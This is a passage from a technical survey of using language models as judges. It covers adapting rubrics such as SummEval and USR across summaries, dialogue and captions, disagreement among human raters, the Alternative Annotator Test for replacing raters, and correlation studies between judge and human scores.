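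A study of nine people in sessions of about an hour cannot show how common drift is, and some of it might stop with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it would stop altogether, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model will produce new outputs. Teachers likewise adjust a marking guide after reading the first essays. PReMISE infers criteria from preferences, so people don't have to state them in advance, but the criteria still depend on the responses in the dataset.

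Written criteria are more useful when standards drift, because they provide a record of changes that would otherwise go unrecorded. But drift also makes it harder to compare a judge's labels with people's. If a developer loosens "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" after 50 of 100 outputs, the first 50 human labels follow the old rule. A judge that applies the new rule perfectly will disagree with some of those labels until someone regrades the outputs.

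## How one rubric is adapted to summaries, dialogue and captions

Many rubrics have a criterion called "consistency", but raters judge it by comparing a summary with its article, a chatbot's reply with the conversation, and a caption with its image. A developer who wants one judge for all three tasks has to decide which criteria to keep as they are, which to redefine and which to drop. A good starting point is the existing schemes for human raters, because many studies test judges against ratings collected with them.

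### Four schemes for human raters

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote of the same 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three people who had written about summarisation scored every summary. Some later papers use a different number of summaries. *Consistency and Coherence from Points of Contextual Similarity* (2021), for example, uses 1,700 because its version includes a 17th system.

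For dialogue, *USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) used Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations in which speakers work interesting facts into their replies. It gathered six replies at each of 60 points in these conversations, four from a model and two from people. Three dialogue researchers rated each reply. *USR* used the same rating questions for 300 replies from PersonaChat, where each speaker plays a character with a short written description.

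Their FED dataset, also from 2020, adds crowd workers' ratings of whole conversations. In 2021, Kasai and colleagues published THumB, a scheme for image captions.

| Scheme | Text rated | Criteria and scales | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | News summary | Coherence, consistency, fluency, relevance (all 1–5) | 1,600 summaries |
| USR | One reply | Understandable, uses knowledge (0–1); natural, maintains context, interesting (1–3); overall quality (1–5) | 660 replies |
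| FED | One reply or a whole conversation | Eight qualities of replies and ten of conversations, mostly on three levels | About 375 replies and 125 conversations |
| THumB | Image caption | Precision, recall (1–5), with deductions for poor fluency, wordiness and non-inclusive language | Captions for 500 images |

Mehri and Eskenazi checked whether their five criteria were complete by using each reply's scores on them to predict its overall score. The predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.965 with the real overall scores, so Mehri and Eskenazi concluded that the criteria were thorough. But raters were instructed to base the overall score on their earlier answers, so the correlation would be high even if the criteria left out something that users care about.

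A longer list of criteria can also make distinctions too fine for raters to apply. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, kept only two of SummEval's four criteria, coherence and consistency, after annotators in earlier experiments with all four had shown close to zero agreement.

### Rewriting consistency and relevance

The table below adapts two SummEval criteria to dialogue and captions. The definitions for summaries paraphrase SummEval's, while the anchors and the other two columns are made up.

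| | Summary | Reply with a supplied fact | Image caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The judge receives** | Article and summary | Conversation, fact and reply | Image and caption |
| **Consistency** | The article supports every statement. | The reply gets the fact right and does not contradict the speaker's earlier turns. Opinions and questions need no support. | The image shows everything the caption describes. |
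| 5 | No unsupported statement | No error or contradiction | No error |
| 3 | A minor detail is wrong | A minor detail is wrong | A minor detail is wrong |
| 1 | A main point is wrong or invented | The fact is wrong, or the speaker contradicts an earlier turn | The main subject or action is wrong |
| **Relevance** | The summary gives the important points and nothing else. | The reply responds to the last turn and uses the fact where it fits. | The caption covers the main subjects, actions and setting. |
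| 5 | All main points, no padding | A direct response | All main elements |
| 3 | One main point missing, or some padding | A loosely related response | One main element missing |
| 1 | Mostly minor points | A response that ignores the last turn | Mostly background details |

The same summary can score differently on consistency and relevance. One SummEval summary is about a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist was filming. According to the summary, the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave the summary an average of 2.0 for consistency but 3.7 for relevance.

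USR's rating instructions include a sample reply that calls *Space Jam* the highest-grossing film of all time. The supplied fact was presumably that it is the highest-grossing basketball film, as another sample reply says. The adapted rubric would give the first reply 5 for relevance, because it follows well from a remark about retired basketball players who go broke, but 1 for consistency. The USR instructions use it as an example of the top score for maintaining context and for being interesting. No USR criterion clearly covers its mistake. "Uses knowledge" gives 0 to replies that do not mention the fact and 1 to those that use it well, but this reply mentions the fact and gets it wrong.

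The caption example comes from *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (Ji, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The image shows four columns of car listings, but the caption describes a two-column grid. The adapted rubric would give the caption about 3 for consistency and 5 for relevance.

In all three tasks, checking consistency involves comparing claims with a source, and the score can depend on the size of an error, but the standard of proof differs. Anything in a summary that the article does not support is a fault, whereas "I loved him in *Star Trek*" is a perfectly good reply even if the supplied fact is about something else. Most of a reply must therefore be tested only for whether it contradicts the fact. Captions need a rule about interpretation, because an image can show that a man's eyes are closed but not that he is tired. One of Ji and colleagues' prompts counts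 a claim as mild hallucination if it is plausible but nobody can verify it from the image.

The meaning of relevance changes more. For summaries, it means selecting the important content. For replies, it means responding to the other speaker, and a good reply may use only a small part of the fact. For captions, it means coverage, which THumB calls recall. SummEval's raters penalised excess information in summaries, but developers of detailed captions usually want more detail. Ji and colleagues instruct their evaluator to prefer specific descriptions and ignore length when comparing captions.

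USR's counterpart to SummEval's fluency is "natural", but the two criteria have conflicting standards. SummEval treats capitalisation errors and sentence fragments as faults in a summary, whereas USR's sample replies are all in lower case, including one that illustrates the top score for naturalness.

USR's "interesting" criterion has no counterpart in SummEval or THumB. The USR instructions give "thats true . i agree ." as an example of a dull reply. That reply would score well on consistency because it makes almost no claims, so a dialogue rubric that omits interest, or engagingness as in FED, could reward a chatbot for saying very little. A summary or caption that says little already loses points for relevance. Coherence is useful for judging summaries but not one-sentence replies or captions, which have nothing to organise.

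Definitions can also shift within one task, as they did in G-Eval's generated steps for coherence. In the judge prompt from *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023), consistency includes whether the summary reproduces "all facts accurately". ChatGPT could interpret that as requiring completeness, which belongs under relevance.

### General rubrics

A developer can tailor criteria at three levels. A general rubric has the same criteria for every text. A task rubric has criteria for one kind of text, such as captions, and an item rubric has criteria for a single question, article or image.

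*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compared rubrics at different levels of detail on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written criteria. The judges, Qwen models of several sizes, were given no rubric, five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by many questions, or the criteria for the specific question. Each judge scored a physician's reply and a deliberately bad one. Judges most often scored the physician's reply higher when they had the question-specific criteria. Coarser criteria produced many ties because both replies met them.

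However, the test favoured item rubrics, because Dhole created the bad replies by having a model follow criteria for unrelated questions. Such replies will usually miss what the question needs but may still look clear and complete. Choosing between two sensible answers to the same question would be a harder test.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps its principles general and adapts the criteria to each comparison. The principles, called a meta-rubric, are instructions for writing rubrics and cover accuracy, efficient wording, empathy and a "surprise factor", among other things. The judge reads a question and two responses, lists the main differences between the responses, and writes weighted criteria for them. It then compares the responses on each criterion, giving a score from −2 to 2, and ordinary code calculates the weighted average.

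Suppose response A is much better on a criterion with weight 3, slightly worse on one with weight 2, and equal on one with weight 1. The score is (6 − 2 + 0)/6, or 0.67 in favour of A. The judge repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order, and the system records a tie if the two results conflict.

With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, the system was right on 90.7% of RewardBench v2, which tests whether a judge can pick the best of several responses. Accuracy fell to 86.2% when the judge wrote its criteria from the question alone, without using the responses. It fell to 85.4% when the judge used the original expert-written meta-rubric instead of the version Jia and colleagues had refined against human preferences. Accuracy therefore seems to depend both on the general principles in the meta-rubric and on adapting the criteria to the responses.

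Jia and colleagues also added principles for particular domains. On a set of Chinese users' preferences in more than 40 categories, from creative writing to medical advice, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 82.3%, or about 17 more correct answers out of roughly 1,200. They saw no benefit on three benchmarks with more objective standards. General principles may be enough where there is a correct answer, but a gain this small is weak evidence that tailoring the principles helps elsewhere.

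### Task rubrics

*CalibratedRubric* changes the scoring rule with the type of task. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, use a language model to sort questions into four types:

- **Evidence reasoning:** each criterion is pass or fail.
- **Decision support:** criteria about whether the advice is actionable count five times as much.
- **High-risk tasks:** violations cost 0.3 or 0.5 points, depending on severity.
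- **Creative tasks:** criteria about creativity count three times as much.

To test whether the types matter, Chen, Sun and colleagues gave some questions the wrong type. With 30% of the types wrong, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 94.9 to 84.0 percentage points. But a wider gap does not mean scores are closer to human judgement. On financial research reports, the tailored rules and plain pass-or-fail scoring both had a correlation of 0.883 with a human ranking of the systems.

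The study had more success with a filter that removes criteria on which judges disagree. If all judges give the same verdict on $a$ of $n$ texts, the criterion gets a score of

$$\hat{q} = \frac{a + 1}{n + 2}$$

and the strictest version of the filter keeps criteria with at least 0.80. With ten texts, a criterion stays if the judges agree on nine of them (10/12, or 0.83) and goes if they agree on eight (9/12, or 0.75). The remaining criteria form a bank, from which the method picks a smaller set that best separates the systems.

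On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human labels rose from 0.604 to 0.743 after filtering. The second figure covers only the criteria the filter kept, and the paper does not report how many there were. For the financial reports, the filter removed more than half of each rubric, keeping 286 of 624 criteria for decision support and 81 of 195 for evidence reasoning. Kappa rose to 0.97 in both cases, but the reference labels came from a language model.

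The filter may thus improve agreement by dropping the criteria that are hardest to judge. It is likely to keep a criterion such as "names the filing deadline" but may drop "explains why this option suits the client", even though a client might care more about the second. Agreement among judges is also a weak filter, since on JudgmentBench a criterion's filter score had a correlation of only 0.127 with how well the judges matched people on it.

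### Item rubrics

Dhole's method, RubricRAG, generates a rubric for each question using physicians' rubrics for similar questions. A search model finds the 20 most similar questions in a training set, and Qwen3-14B uses them and their rubrics to write criteria and points for the new question.

One HealthBench question comes from a woman in labour at a rural health post that cannot perform surgery. The physicians' rubric has 14 criteria, some of them specific, such as what to do about heavy bleeding. Without examples, Qwen3-14B wrote ten fairly general criteria. Five of them had negative points, and all five penalised things a good reply should do. For instance, a reply would lose 5 points if it "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive and negative points each add up to 17, so a reply that met all ten criteria would score 0. With examples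 from similar questions, the model made this mistake in only one of its five negative criteria. The new rubric was also more specific, but it was repetitive, with several criteria about transfer to a better-equipped hospital.

Dhole then used each type of rubric to score physician-written replies to 300 questions. The table shows how these scores correlated with scores from the physicians' own rubrics.

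| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubrics | Spearman correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| No examples | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| After training on physicians' rubrics | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Randomly chosen examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| RubricRAG, with written reasoning | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| RubricRAG, without written reasoning | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| *Physicians' rubrics, for comparison* | 1.000 | 0.366 |

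RubricRAG did best, and its average scores were close to those from the physicians' rubrics, but a correlation of 0.545 leaves a lot of disagreement about individual replies. The same small judge, Qwen3-4B, applied all the rubrics, so the figures measure how well one rubric can replace another for that judge, not how well either set of scores matches a physician's opinion of the reply.

For detailed image captions, RubiCap and MoCo Rubric generate a separate rubric for each image and use the rubric scores to train a captioning model. RubiCap, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2026, generates the rubrics once, before training. When Ji and colleagues re-ran RubiCap, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the rubrics and GPT-5.6-terra judged the captions.

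MoCo Rubric, Ji and colleagues' method, writes new rubrics as the captioning model improves. For each image, the model produces 16 captions. A rubric writer receives the image, two reference captions and four of the 16, and writes criteria for differences that affect quality. If the image shows five masks and the captions disagree about the number, the criterion should require "five", and "multiple masks" should fail. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge scores each caption by the weighted share of criteria it meets. The captioning model, rubric writer and judge all start from the same trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B. The rubric writer and judge share one set of parameters, which moves 1% of the way towards the captioning model's parameters after each training step.

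The judge in MoCo Rubric sees the caption and the rubric but not the image, so it checks the caption against the rubric and does not penalize mistakes the rubric leaves out. In Ji and colleagues' example of the car listings, the caption with two columns passes if the criterion requires only a grid of cars.

Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the resulting captions with those of the original Qwen3-VL-8B. It rated MoCo Rubric's captions better in 72.8% of cases and RubiCap's in 69.9%. Rewriting the rubrics during training may explain little of this advantage. In another test, on two of the five benchmarks and with a separate model for each of the three roles, rewritten rubrics raised the win rate by only 0.85 percentage points over fixed ones.

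Ji and colleagues also compared their evaluators with human labels on 500 pairs of captions. Two annotators labelled each pair without knowing which model had written which caption, then settled on a final label. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched that label on 429 of 499 valid responses (86.0%), and GPT-5.6 Sol on 412 of 497 (82.9%). These figures are not corrected for chance. The comparison tested only the evaluators that chose between whole captions, so it supports the win rates but does not validate the rubric scores used in training.

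### Fit and comparability

A shared rubric allows comparisons across tasks only if its words mean the same thing in each. Mehri and Eskenazi's data suggest that meanings can differ even between two kinds of dialogue. "Uses knowledge" meant using a fact in Topical-Chat and using the character description in PersonaChat. The original human replies averaged 0.72 on this criterion in Topical-Chat and 0.56 in PersonaChat, but their overall quality was slightly higher in PersonaChat (4.36 against 4.25). Leaving out the character description probably harms a chat less than leaving out the fact it is about. A developer who compared only the "knowledge" scores might conclude that the PersonaChat replies were worse.

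Narrower wording helps, but it does not make tasks equally difficult. "Contains no false statement" means much the same for a reply and a caption, but a 200-word caption has many more chances to fail than a ten-word reply.

Scores from item rubrics are hard to compare even within one task. A caption that scores 0.8 on an easy rubric may be worse than one that scores 0.6 on a strict rubric for another image. MoCo Rubric avoids this problem in training by comparing only captions of the same image under the same rubric.

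Rubrics that change during training also make progress harder to see. In Ji and colleagues' training runs, the average score under RubiCap's fixed rubrics rose from 0.65 in the first 100 steps to 0.76 in steps 201 to 300. Under MoCo Rubric's changing rubrics, the average was 0.59 in steps 201 to 300 and 0.58 after that, although the final MoCo captions won more of the outside comparisons. The two runs had different judges and starting points, so their scores were not on the same scale.

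A developer can still use item rubrics to compare systems if every system answers the same items and the rubrics stay fixed. To compare results across tasks, it is safer to count how often each system beats a common baseline on its own task. These counts show where a new model has improved most over the old one, but not whether its captions are more truthful than its summaries.

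## How far human raters agree, and when a model may replace them

Most evidence about language-model judges comes from comparing their scores with people's. But two people who rate the same text often disagree, so how closely a judge should match people depends on how closely people match one another.

### Why raters disagree

Expertise alone did not produce agreement among the people who rated the SummEval summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 among crowd workers and only 0.41 among experts. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the scores on which they differed most and could see their colleagues' scores. The review probably corrected some mistakes, but it also meant that the experts' scores were no longer independent.

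Even the pooled alpha of 0.71 overstates how consistent the experts were on some criteria. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an alpha of 0.55 for coherence alone and 0.40 for relevance alone. Pooling the criteria probably raises alpha because the experts agreed that nearly all summaries were fluent and that far fewer were coherent.

Raters may also interpret a criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Even raters who share a definition can have different tastes, for example in how long an answer should be, and averaging the ratings hides these differences.

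Medical experts disagree too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on whether chatbot replies met HealthBench's criteria. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians answering at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Agreement corrected for chance was therefore only about 0.36.

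Few of the physicians were consistently strict or lenient. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to inconsistent judgement of particular cases. This claim is too strong because their model had no term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad replies.

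The study's clearest finding is that physicians disagreed more when information was missing. They split on 28.0% of cases in which the user's question was ambiguous or left out context, compared with 13.4% of cases in which the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. Benchmark developers could therefore reduce disagreement by adding the missing details, but probably not by much, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

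### An unequal comparison

Some studies conclude that a model judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. This can be misleading if they compare the model with the average or majority of several raters, but compare each person with only one other rater.

Suppose several raters check summaries for factual errors, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, because two correct raters outvote a mistaken one. The table compares a judge that is right only 73% of the time with a new human rater.

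| | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| New human rater (right 80% of the time) | 68% | 74% |
| Judge (right 73% of the time) | 64% | 68% |

The judge makes 27 mistakes per 100 summaries, and a person makes 20. The person also agrees more often than the judge does, both with another person and with the majority. The two can look equally good if the judge's 68% agreement with the majority is compared with the 68% agreement between two people, but those figures measure different things.

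The same thing happens with real ratings. On relevance in SummEval, Elangovan and colleagues found an alpha of 0.38 between Mistral Large 2, a 2024 judge, and the experts' median score, close to the 0.40 among the experts. The alpha between the judge and a single expert was 0.30.

Uncertain labels can also make a judge look better than it is. Elangovan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet on MNLI, where five people had labelled whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, the judge's alpha with the majority label was 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among people. The picture changed when they grouped the items by how many people had chosen the most common label:

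| Items | Alpha among people | Judge's alpha with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appeared to outperform people only where people disagreed. Even random labels can appear to outperform people in those cases, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, any third answer will match one of them.

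However, the grouping exaggerates the contrast, because human agreement on unanimous items is 1.00 by definition. A sixth person would probably not have matched all of those labels either. The unanimous items are still the best ones for finding a judge's mistakes, because five people are unlikely to have made the same error.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid the unequal comparison by measuring the model and each person against the same group of raters. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test has five steps:

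1. **Leave one rater out.** For each item, calculate how closely the model's rating matches those of the remaining raters, and do the same for the rater left out. With categories, the measure is the share of remaining raters who chose the same label. With numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
2. **Count wins.** The model gets a point for each item on which it matches the others at least as well as the person does. The person gets a point on the same terms, so a tie counts for both. Dividing by the number of items gives the model's rate, $\rho^f$, and the person's rate, $\rho^h$.
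3. **Allow for cost.** A model is cheaper than a person, so the test lets it be slightly worse, by a margin $\varepsilon$. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts.
4. **Test each rater.** Repeat the comparison for every rater, using a paired t-test to check whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. A correction for multiple tests limits false positives.
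5. **Calculate the winning rate.** This is the share of raters for whom the model passes step 4. A winning rate of at least 0.5 justifies replacing people with the model.

For example, suppose three raters give a summary 4, 4 and 2, and the model gives it 4. When the test leaves out the rater who gave a 2, the model matches the other two and wins. When it leaves out one of the raters who gave a 4, the model and that rater tie.

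Suppose that over 100 items the model gets 70 points and an expert gets 75, with 45 ties. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the other two experts' results are the same, the model passes all three comparisons even after the correction, and its winning rate is 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it passes none of them. A model can therefore "win" while doing slightly worse than the person, and the allowance $\varepsilon$ is largest for experts, whose tasks are often those where mistakes matter most.

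Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets and six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B v0.3. The last two could not process images, so they were not tested on the two vision-language tasks, Lesion and KiloGram. The table shows results for prompts without examples.

| Dataset | Task | Raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
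| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Choose the better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer questions about climate articles | 4 trained raters | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer a review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| SummEval | Score summaries on four criteria | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
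| 10K Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 trained raters | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained raters | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Models passed in 25 of 56 cases. With four examples in the prompt, two models also passed on SummEval, so MT-Bench was the only dataset where no model passed under any prompt.

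Results for a whole dataset can hide differences between criteria. On Lesion, all four models passed on the number of colours and on bluish areas, but none passed on asymmetry or irregular borders. On SummEval, five of six models passed on coherence and none on fluency.

Mistral 7B was the only model to pass on SummEval's consistency criterion, although its scores had a correlation of just 0.10 with the experts'. The experts gave a 5 in 89% of their ratings, and Mistral gave a 5 to 97% of summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass, and they propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. A developer should also check the correlation, because a judge that almost never gives a low score cannot find the inconsistent summaries.

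Calderon and colleagues also proved that the ideal judge under their test would always predict the raters' average score or, for categories, their most common label. On every item, it would match the other raters at least as well as any individual rater does. Such a judge could outperform every rater without identifying anything they had missed, because an average contains less random error than one person's score.

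A 2026 successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues), covers newer models and works when different people rate different items. It draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 with only human ratings, it must be reliably above 0.56 after the replacement.

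Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 cases when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Choosing the best of up to five prompts for each case raised this to 95, but choosing a prompt after seeing the results also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Even with newer models, whether a model can replace human raters still depends heavily on the task.

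One of the datasets, CIFAR-10H, has known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether models that passed were also accurate. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means much less when human raters barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once agreement between the human raters fell below an alpha of 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a lower alpha, including one for synthetic speech at 0.01.

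### Items with more than one defensible rating

Both tests treat agreement among raters as the goal, but some texts have more than one reasonable rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between asking raters for a single answer (forced choice) and asking them for every answer they consider reasonable (a response set).

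Suppose a person and a model judge would both accept either "toxic" or "not toxic" as a label for a sarcastic comment. If they must choose one, the person may choose "not toxic" and the judge "toxic", which counts as a disagreement even though they accept the same labels. Two raters can also choose the same label when only one of them would accept the alternative. The labels a rater would accept are called the rater's response set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot recover these sets, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the options include one for every possible set, such as "maybe" for "both yes and no".

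Guerdan and colleagues then examined how this affects the choice of judge by comparing five models with human toxicity ratings of online comments. The raters had been forced to choose one label, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who did not choose "toxic" would also have accepted that label. They measured how often each judge's decision to allow or remove a comment would match the raters' decision.

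When the assumed rate was between 0% and 20%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge. At 30%, Mistral Small made the same decision as the raters for 84% of comments and Claude for 55%. Claude still agreed more with the majority label, so a developer who chose a judge by that measure would have picked one that was 34% worse.

The assumed rate mattered more than the choice of judge: Mistral Small's result rose from 6% to 100% as that rate went from 0% to 40%. The study therefore shows that forced choices can lead researchers to choose the wrong judge, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers would have to collect response sets from people. In simulations, one rating per item with the missing options added worked as well as three ratings per item without them.

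### Ratings without a stable preference

Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that people will answer a question even if they have no opinion, and matching such answers proves little about a judge. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Other people form a preference on the spot, so the wording of the question or the order of the options can change it.

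The evidence comes from two collections of human feedback on language models. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, so inconsistency may not account for the whole effect.

The objection applies more to some criteria than to others. Preference has little to do with whether a summary gives the wrong date, but judging whether a reply is "appropriate" may depend on values the rater has never had to put into words. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between clearly better and worse answers reflect stable preferences.

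Researchers can test whether a rater's preferences are stable by repeating items in a later session, rewording the question or reversing the order of the answers. If a preference stays the same, a model that matches it has matched a real preference rather than an effect of timing, wording or order. But a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass these tests while rating the wrong quality.

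Expert raters are more likely to have relevant knowledge and settled standards, but results from SummEval and HealthBench show that they can still disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues add that even well-informed people may lack stable opinions on questions they have not considered.

A third option is to have the judge predict the spread of ratings instead of one correct label. Some methods model each rater separately, while Elangovan and colleagues compare whole distributions. They group items by the median human rating and, within each group, compare the share of human ratings at each level, $p_c$, with the judge's share, $m_c$. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

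$$JS = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c p_c \log_2\frac{p_c}{q_c} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c m_c \log_2\frac{m_c}{q_c}, \qquad q_c = \frac{p_c + m_c}{2}$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The final figure is an average over the groups, weighted by their size. If people give equal numbers of 2s, 3s and 4s to a group of summaries and the judge gives only 3s, the medians match perfectly but the divergence is 0.46.

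Score distributions showed that Mistral Large 2 never gave a 1 for coherence and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. But comparing distributions pools the items, so it can miss a judge that gives the right mix of scores to the wrong texts.

Matching the spread is also useful only if the spread reflects real differences of opinion. Repeated ratings could show how much of it comes from raters' inconsistency, but no physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists examined the same samples twice. For samples with atypia, a borderline abnormality, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A judge that matched the spread of those diagnoses would partly be reproducing the pathologists' inconsistency.

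## Correlation studies on summaries, dialogue and captions

In most tests of a judge, researchers have it score texts that people have already rated, then calculate how well the two sets of scores correlate. This avoids the cost of collecting new ratings and lets different teams test their judges on the same texts.

The correlation depends heavily on how researchers group the texts. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* reports three Spearman correlations between SummEval's consistency ratings and the word-overlap metric ROUGE-1. The correlation is 0.153 when calculated among summaries of the same article and then averaged, 0.137 when all summaries are pooled, and 0.744 when calculated on the systems' average scores. A reader who saw only the last figure might wrongly conclude that word overlap is a good way to find factual errors.

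### Summaries

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on SummEval with GPT-4 as the judge. For each article, they correlated its scores with the experts' ratings across the summaries, then averaged the correlations over all articles. The Spearman correlations were 0.582 for coherence, 0.547 for relevance, 0.507 for consistency and 0.506 for fluency. The paper's headline average is 0.514, but these four figures average 0.536. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the correlations ranged from 0.385 to 0.440.

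The choice of statistic affected which version of G-Eval looked better. Weighting the scores by their probabilities, which breaks ties, raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.502 to 0.514 but lowered the average Kendall's tau from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues consider the unweighted version's higher tau misleading, because a judge that gives two summaries the same score cannot put them in the wrong order. The common variant of tau also adjusts for ties.

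Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, also tested GPT-4 on much of the same data, but found a lower correlation for coherence (0.427) and a higher one for consistency (0.556). They asked for a one-sentence reason before each score, used only the 12 systems that write summaries in their own words, and pooled all 1,200 summaries. Any of these choices could explain the differences.

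They also calculated the correlation separately for each system. With ChatGPT as the judge, the correlations for consistency differed by up to 0.5 between systems. A developer who had tested the judge on one summariser would have learned little about how well it worked on another.

The judges also tended to do worse on better systems. Shen and colleagues measured this by correlating each system's average human score with the judge's correlation with human scores on that system. A result near 0 would mean the judge worked equally well on good and bad systems. The result was −0.81 for ChatGPT on consistency and −0.96 for GPT-4 on relevance.

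Part of this pattern may be statistical. If nearly all of a system's summaries deserve a 5, their human scores barely vary, and much of what variation remains is noise that no judge could predict. ROUGE showed no significant decline, but its correlations were already so low that they had little room to fall. Whatever the cause, a correlation from systems of mixed quality can overstate how well a judge separates good summaries from slightly better ones. ChatGPT's scores ranked whole systems in the same order as the experts' did in 58.5 of 66 pairs, averaged over the four criteria, but in only 7 of the 11 closest pairs, and GPT-4 did no better.

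In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges on summaries of 150 documents, in English and in Chinese translation. The documents came from six domains: news, government reports, medical papers, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. Eight systems summarised the English versions and seven summarised the Chinese ones, producing 2,250 summaries.

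The rubric uses counts instead of ratings from 1 to 5. Annotators checked each summary sentence for factual errors, which gave a percentage for faithfulness. They also checked which of the document's key facts each sentence contained, which gave percentages for completeness and conciseness. Krippendorff's alpha among three annotators was 0.58 for errors and 0.79 for key facts. The table shows Pearson correlations between the judges' percentages and the human ones for individual summaries.

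| Judge | Faithfulness (English / Chinese) | Completeness (English / Chinese) | Conciseness (English / Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

In English, a different judge did best on each of the three criteria. Qwen did best on faithfulness but worst on the other two. All four judges did worse on faithfulness in Chinese than in English.

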